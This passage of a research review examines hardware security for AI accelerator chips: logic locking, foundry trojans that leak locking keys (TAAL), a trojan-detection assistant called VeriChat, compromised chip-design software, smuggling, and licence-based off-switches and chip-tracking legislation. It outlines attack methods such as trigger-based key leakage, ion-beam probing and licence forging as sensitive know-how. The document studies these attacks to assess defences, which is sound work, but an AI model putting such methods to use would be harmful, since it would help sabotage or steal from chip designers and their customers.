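The method runs within a commercial design flow and rearranges the layout to leave fewer free resources. Wang and colleagues tested it on designs from two international contests on protecting layouts, held in 2022 and 2023. They report that it withstood attempts to insert actual trojans and four attacks designed to read the key from the netlist, including OMLA, SCOPE and MuxLink. They call the overhead in area, power and speed "reasonable".

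All four attacks work without an oracle. Wang and colleagues argue that locks should be tested against attacks of this kind, because no unlocked chip exists when the foundry makes the first batch. But by the second batch, unlocked chips may be on sale. The foundry could use one to recover the key, then remove the key gates and add a trojan to the later chips. A designer who expects several production runs would need a lock that also resists the SAT attack.

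TroLLoc protects only against added circuits. Swapping one cell for another of the same size needs no free space, so TroLLoc would not stop the changes that Dorschel and colleagues made to Ibex. It might even be counterproductive against a trojan key, because it adds more key gates, and ordinary key gates in cryptographic circuits have turned out to have wrong keys that cause harm.

### AI tools that look for trojans

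*Аппаратные бэкдоры — ВСЁ. Новый ИИ-инструмент выявляет их за считанные секунды* (Antipov, July 2026) reports on VeriChat, an AI assistant from the University of Florida. The article's evidence supports much more modest claims than its headline, which says that hardware backdoors are finished and that the tool finds them within seconds.

VeriChat answers questions about chip security using a collection of 28,221 research papers and other public sources, and can run checks on uploaded designs. In a demonstration, its developers hid a trojan in part of an AES encryption circuit. After receiving the bytes DE, AD and BE, the circuit leaked the encryption key one bit at a time through a status signal. Random inputs would trigger the leak about six times in 100 million clock cycles. VeriChat found unnecessary memory elements, reproduced the leak in eight cycles and proved mathematically that the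 design could reveal the key.

That proof is useful because it doesn't depend on a tester happening to try the right three bytes. But, as Antipov points out, the same team built the tool and planted the trojan, so the demonstration is little evidence of how the tool would handle unfamiliar attacks. A trojan that recognises its trigger in a single step, like TroLL, might contain no extra memory elements to attract attention.

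VeriChat's accuracy of 87.73% is for its answers to questions, not the share of trojans it found. About one answer in eight was wrong. When the developers asked about technologies that don't exist, it rejected 92% of the questions.

VeriChat checks a design before manufacture, which could help a company that buys circuit blocks from other firms. It can't find a trojan that the foundry adds later, and a trojan key leaves nothing suspicious in the design files. Anyone examining a finished chip would first have to recover its netlist by imaging. In 2023 the researchers at Bochum expected machine learning to find the changes they had missed at 28 nm. Three years later, Dorschel and colleagues found those changes in the same images with a fixed geometric method that ran on a laptop.

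## Who is trusted with designs, keys and licences

Logic locking lets a design house use a foundry it doesn't trust, but somebody still has to generate the correct key, store it and load it into every chip. Anyone who does one of these jobs could leak the key, and whoever loads it could load a trojan key instead. A design house that does all three jobs itself has to trust only its own staff and software. If it sends the key to a test facility, the facility can unlock as many of the chips as it can get.

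Since chips of the same design normally share one correct key, a single leak unlocks every copy, and the design house can't issue a new key without changing the masks. EPIC encrypts the correct key so that the company loading it can't read it. The design house must then trust whoever runs the computer that encrypts keys, because that person can approve extra chips or a wrong key.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends several standard ways to protect keys in a related system of chip licences. These include keeping keys in hardware security modules, which use a key without revealing it, storing encrypted backups in different places, and requiring several independent parties to approve each use. A design house could protect its locking key in the same ways. But a simple lock needs the raw key, so the module would have to release it to the machine that loads it into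 the chips, and could no longer protect it there.

### Getting the key out of a finished chip

A foundry can steal the key even if everybody who handles it is honest. *TAAL* (Jain, Zhou and Guin, 2019) describes an attack on any lock that stores its key on the chip. The foundry adds a small hardware trojan to the layout, and the design house later unlocks the altered chip in the normal way. The foundry then buys that chip, triggers the trojan and reads the key from the chip's outputs. With the key, it can unlock all its extra chips.

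The foundry finds the key wires by tracing them from the key gates back to the memory. In the simplest version of the attack, the foundry puts a multiplexer in front of an output. The multiplexer normally passes on the correct signal, but passes on a key bit when the trigger appears. The foundry doesn't need to understand the lock or the rest of the circuit to do this.

A tester who accidentally triggered this trojan might recognise the raw key. Jain and colleagues therefore describe a version that taps a wire after the key gate, where the key bit has been combined with an ordinary signal. If the gate is an XOR, the wire carries either the key bit or its inverse, depending on that signal. The attacker chose the input and so knows which it is, but someone else who saw the output would not.

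The trigger is a rare combination of signals. Jain and colleagues assume that the foundry has the factory's test patterns, so it can choose a combination that none of those patterns produces. It can also add a counter, so that the trigger must occur several times in a row. The trigger stays predictable despite the lock, because TAAL takes it from the chip's inputs and from internal wires that no key gate affects.

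Encrypting the key for each chip doesn't stop this attack, since the chip has to decrypt the key before its gates can use it. General defences against added circuits, such as photographing the gates or filling the chip's empty space, work better. But the foundry needs the design house to unlock only one altered chip. If the foundry paid for a second version of some masks, it could mix a few altered chips into an otherwise unaltered order, and an inspector who examined a small sample would probably miss them.

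TAAL is of little use for planting a backdoor in an accelerator, because a foundry willing to alter the masks could add the backdoor directly. Its main use is to unlock extra chips for sale.

An attacker who can't alter the chip can open an unlocked one and probe it. Jain and colleagues explain that a focused ion beam, a tool that removes and deposits material with nanoscale precision, can cut through protective layers to reach the wires that carry the key. Tamper-proof memory doesn't prevent this, because the key must leave the memory to reach the gates. Jain and colleagues say designers can make probing difficult by covering the wires with shields or adding microscopic pyramids that scatter the light used to read signals optically.

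Chips made with processes below 7 nanometres are also harder to attack because, as Petrie points out, their features are too fine for most common ion-beam tools. Small accelerators for cameras and similar devices often use older processes, so they may lack this protection. If chips share a key, an attacker has to succeed on only one of them.

### Compromised design software

The design house also has to trust its software. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, October 2026) examines how an attacker could reach a chip through the programs used to design it. Those programs depend on many smaller pieces of software from other suppliers, and an attacker who alters one of them might never need access to the design house or the foundry.

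Hashmat and colleagues list 717 possible attacks through chip-design software, each combining a way into the software, the design stage it affects and the harm it could do. They judged each combination using evidence from real tools and rated 60 as highly feasible. They implemented only three attacks, on a design flow built from open-source tools including the synthesis program Yosys, and discussed a fourth as speculation.

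In one industry survey, more than 90% of software projects in the computer hardware and semiconductor sector contained open-source components. A 2024 audit by Synopsys found at least one known vulnerability in 84% of the projects it examined. That figure overstates the danger, since many vulnerabilities are harmless in the program that contains them. The three attacks used open-source tools, so they don't show how exposed the commercial tools for large accelerators are. Cadence, which sells such tools, acknowledges in its annual report that open-source code in its products could create vulnerabilities.

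Locking gives little protection if the design software is compromised, because the software that adds the lock has access to both the original netlist and the correct key. It could copy them before the foundry receives anything. It could also add a trojan to the layout. An inspector who later compared the finished chip with that layout would miss the trojan, because it would be in both.

### Smuggled and counterfeit chips

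The trojan-key attack depends on buyers getting accelerators from unauthorised dealers. There is now good evidence that such dealers sell advanced AI chips. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anybody was diverting them. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he told the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

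In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says that Nvidia has deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggling, but that no company can stop smuggling alone. In July, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* that the company had also cut its list of approved buyers and sent inspectors to check whether their businesses were genuine.

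The smuggled chips were genuine and were diverted after Nvidia sold them. A smuggler doesn't normally have the netlist, and without it couldn't work out a trojan key. The smuggling shows that a market exists, but it doesn't show that a foundry has supplied that market with overproduced or sabotaged chips. The market would suit a foundry that wanted to sell such chips, because a buyer of smuggled chips can hardly ask the manufacturer to check them.

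The evidence on counterfeits is weaker. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. A counterfeit can be an old chip with a new label, so this doesn't show that anyone is selling unauthorised copies of a locked accelerator. Osborne also describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Toronto reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by changing one bit in a graphics processor's memory.

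| Claim | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dealers sell genuine AI chips without authorisation | Documented, and accepted by Nvidia's chief executive |
| Counterfeit chips enter distribution channels | Press report |
| An altered chip can reveal its locking key | Trojan designs for standard test circuits |
| Attackers can reach a chip design through its software | Three attacks on open-source tools |
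| An accelerator trojan can make a network misread a stop sign | Demonstration on a reprogrammable chip |
| A trojan key can make an accelerator fail on one class | Software simulation |

The researchers built the accelerator trojans they studied, and none of their experiments confirmed a trojan in a commercial AI chip. This is only weak evidence that no such trojan exists, because they were testing attacks, not searching chips on the market.

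### Where companies use locking

Some companies use logic locking. Examples include the MiG-V processor, Synopsys's TestMAX software and the two industry-adopted locks that Mankali and colleagues broke. It isn't clear from these examples how many chips on sale are locked, and none of them involves a neural accelerator.

Government research programmes are also poor evidence that locking is used in practice. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded work on hiding circuit designs from foundries, including locking, but this doesn't show that any military system contains a locked chip. Whether locking is used matters because the trojan-key attack is possible only if the designer has locked the accelerator in a suitable place.

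### Chips that need a renewable licence

Since 2024 several researchers have proposed a different kind of lock for AI chips. The chip would need a digital licence that expires, and a regulator or another authority would decide whether to renew it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this offline licensing.

Such a system needs a licence that sets how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could count clock cycles, arithmetic operations or data transfers. O'Gara and colleagues point to a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from the research organisation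 RAND in which a chip without a valid licence would fall back to 1% of its normal performance.

Petrie describes the most detailed design. It puts thousands of small circuits called security blocks throughout the accelerator, and each one controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as an addition or the routing of data. Every block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the operation it controls is unavailable.
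2. The block generates a random 128-bit number called a nonce. The chip sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with a private key. The signed nonce is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops until it receives another licence.

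If a licence allows 1,000 operations, the block stops after 1,000 additions. Resending the old licence does nothing, because the block now requires a signature on a new nonce. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, a new nonce would have about a $10^{-25}$ chance of matching an old one.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly to check the signature. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100.

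Petrie also suggests blocks that would stay secure even if public-key cryptography were broken. One type shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence reveals 50 that the nonce selects. After about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits. Petrie estimates that forging a licence would then take $2^{25}$ guesses, or about a year at one guess a second.

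That estimate assumes that 25 of the 50 requested bits are unknown. If the block issues a new nonce after each wrong guess, some nonces will select fewer unknown bits. The attacker knows each requested bit with probability 1/2 and otherwise guesses it correctly with probability 1/2. Each bit is therefore right with probability 3/4, and an attempt succeeds with probability about $(3/4)^{50}$. The attacker would need about 1.8 million attempts on average, or six weeks at two seconds each. Such blocks also need somebody to load and guard a secret, which the public-key design avoids.

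### How a licence differs from a locking key

| | Logic locking | Petrie's off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| What unlocks the chip | One key, usually the same for every chip | A new signature for each block |
| How long it lasts | Permanently | Until the allowance runs out |
| Secret on the chip | The correct key | None in the main design |
| Intended effect when it is missing | Wrong outputs | The chip stops |
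| Who must keep a secret | Whoever generates, stores or loads the key | The authoriser |

A licence is also harder to turn into a trojan key, because the block either accepts or rejects it. An attacker can't choose a wrong licence that makes the block add numbers incorrectly.

The difference is less clear when only some licences lapse. Ansari describes a block without an allowance as "introducing faults" that make the chip unusable. The circuitry that delivers the licences is outside the blocks, and Petrie assumes that an attacker may control it. Such an attacker could withhold licences from a few chosen blocks. If one unlicensed block stalls the whole chip, the attacker only causes an outage. If the block stops adding while the others carry on, the chip might produce repeatable errors much like those of a locked chip with a wrong key. Nobody appears to have tested this. A designer could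 prevent such errors by making a lapsed block halt all the work that depends on it.

As with signed locking keys, a dishonest foundry could replace the built-in public key with its own and sign its own licences. Petrie proposes countering this by auditing the design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips, which would be very slow for a large accelerator.

### The case for licences and the objections

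Supporters want a way to control chips after they leave the factory. If a thief stole an accelerator or a dealer smuggled it abroad, the authoriser could refuse to renew its licence, and the chip would stop working even if its new owner kept it offline. Petrie adds that governments could react quickly if a common way of developing AI turned out to be dangerous. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable control over chips could make governments less inclined to ban exports to whole countries.

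*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks the accelerator's activity. Rival states could then prove that they were keeping an agreement, for example on the size of training runs, without revealing their models. The second processor could also enforce the rules, and block the accelerator if its owner failed to install regular updates.

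The most serious objection is that somebody would gain the power to switch off other people's computers. Ansari sees this as more a political problem than a technical one, because many states would refuse to depend on a foreign authority for their chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance or to suppress legitimate activity.

Petrie and colleagues propose sharing control among a group of states. The chips stop unless the group keeps renewing their licences, so the voting rule determines who can shut them down. If every member has to sign, any one of them can shut down all the chips by refusing, while if a majority is enough, it can cut off the others. Sharing control does protect against theft, because a thief would need several members' keys.

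Anyone who stole the authoriser's private keys could license every chip, and anyone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches to limit the damage. Because the public key is part of the circuitry, each batch would then need a change to at least one mask.

Petrie argues that the attacker has the harder task, because it has to disable thousands of blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. This is a good argument when the attacker edits chips with an ion beam, but it doesn't apply when the attacker steals the signing key or finds a design flaw that all the blocks share. Petrie therefore recommends several types of block in each chip.

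No working version of these on-chip mechanisms exists, according to a study that Ansari cites. The same review includes an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have the feature. Ansari argues that designers should aim for chips that reveal tampering rather than tamper-proof ones. International inspectors could then respond to violations, as they do with nuclear material.

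### US law and the dispute over backdoors

American lawmakers have moved towards tracking chips rather than disabling them. In early 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill that would have required exported chips to verify their location and prevented unlicensed chips from starting. Foster now cosponsors the Chip Security Act, which focuses on location. A draft of the act did not require kill switches and left measures such as slowing a chip down for a later study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The draft also prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

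A chip can show roughly where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. O'Gara and colleagues explain that each server measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay an answer, but this only makes the location less certain. However, an owner who extracts the chip's private signing key can put it in a second chip and leave that chip at the approved address. Tracking, like locking, therefore depends on keeping a secret well protected.

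The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 doesn't require this method and would let the Commerce Department choose one. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that periodic inspections could be enough, but objects that owners could move chips before an inspector arrived.

The industry disagrees about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm this.

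On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new chip-tracking requirements for companies. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. A former White House official cited in the article said the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require foreign users to obtain a licence for remote access to AI chips. That licence would be permission from the government, not a digital licence that the chip checks.

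China's government and Nvidia both oppose location checks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, and the company denied that its products contained backdoors or kill switches. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem, because either could make foreign customers stop trusting its chips. A location check that measures how long a chip takes to return a signed answer doesn't require the ability to switch the chip off, but a buyer in China can't easily verify that the chip contains no other hidden functions.

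Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design of their checking processor and let all the parties monitor its supply chain. The buyer would still have to confirm that the delivered chip matched the published design.
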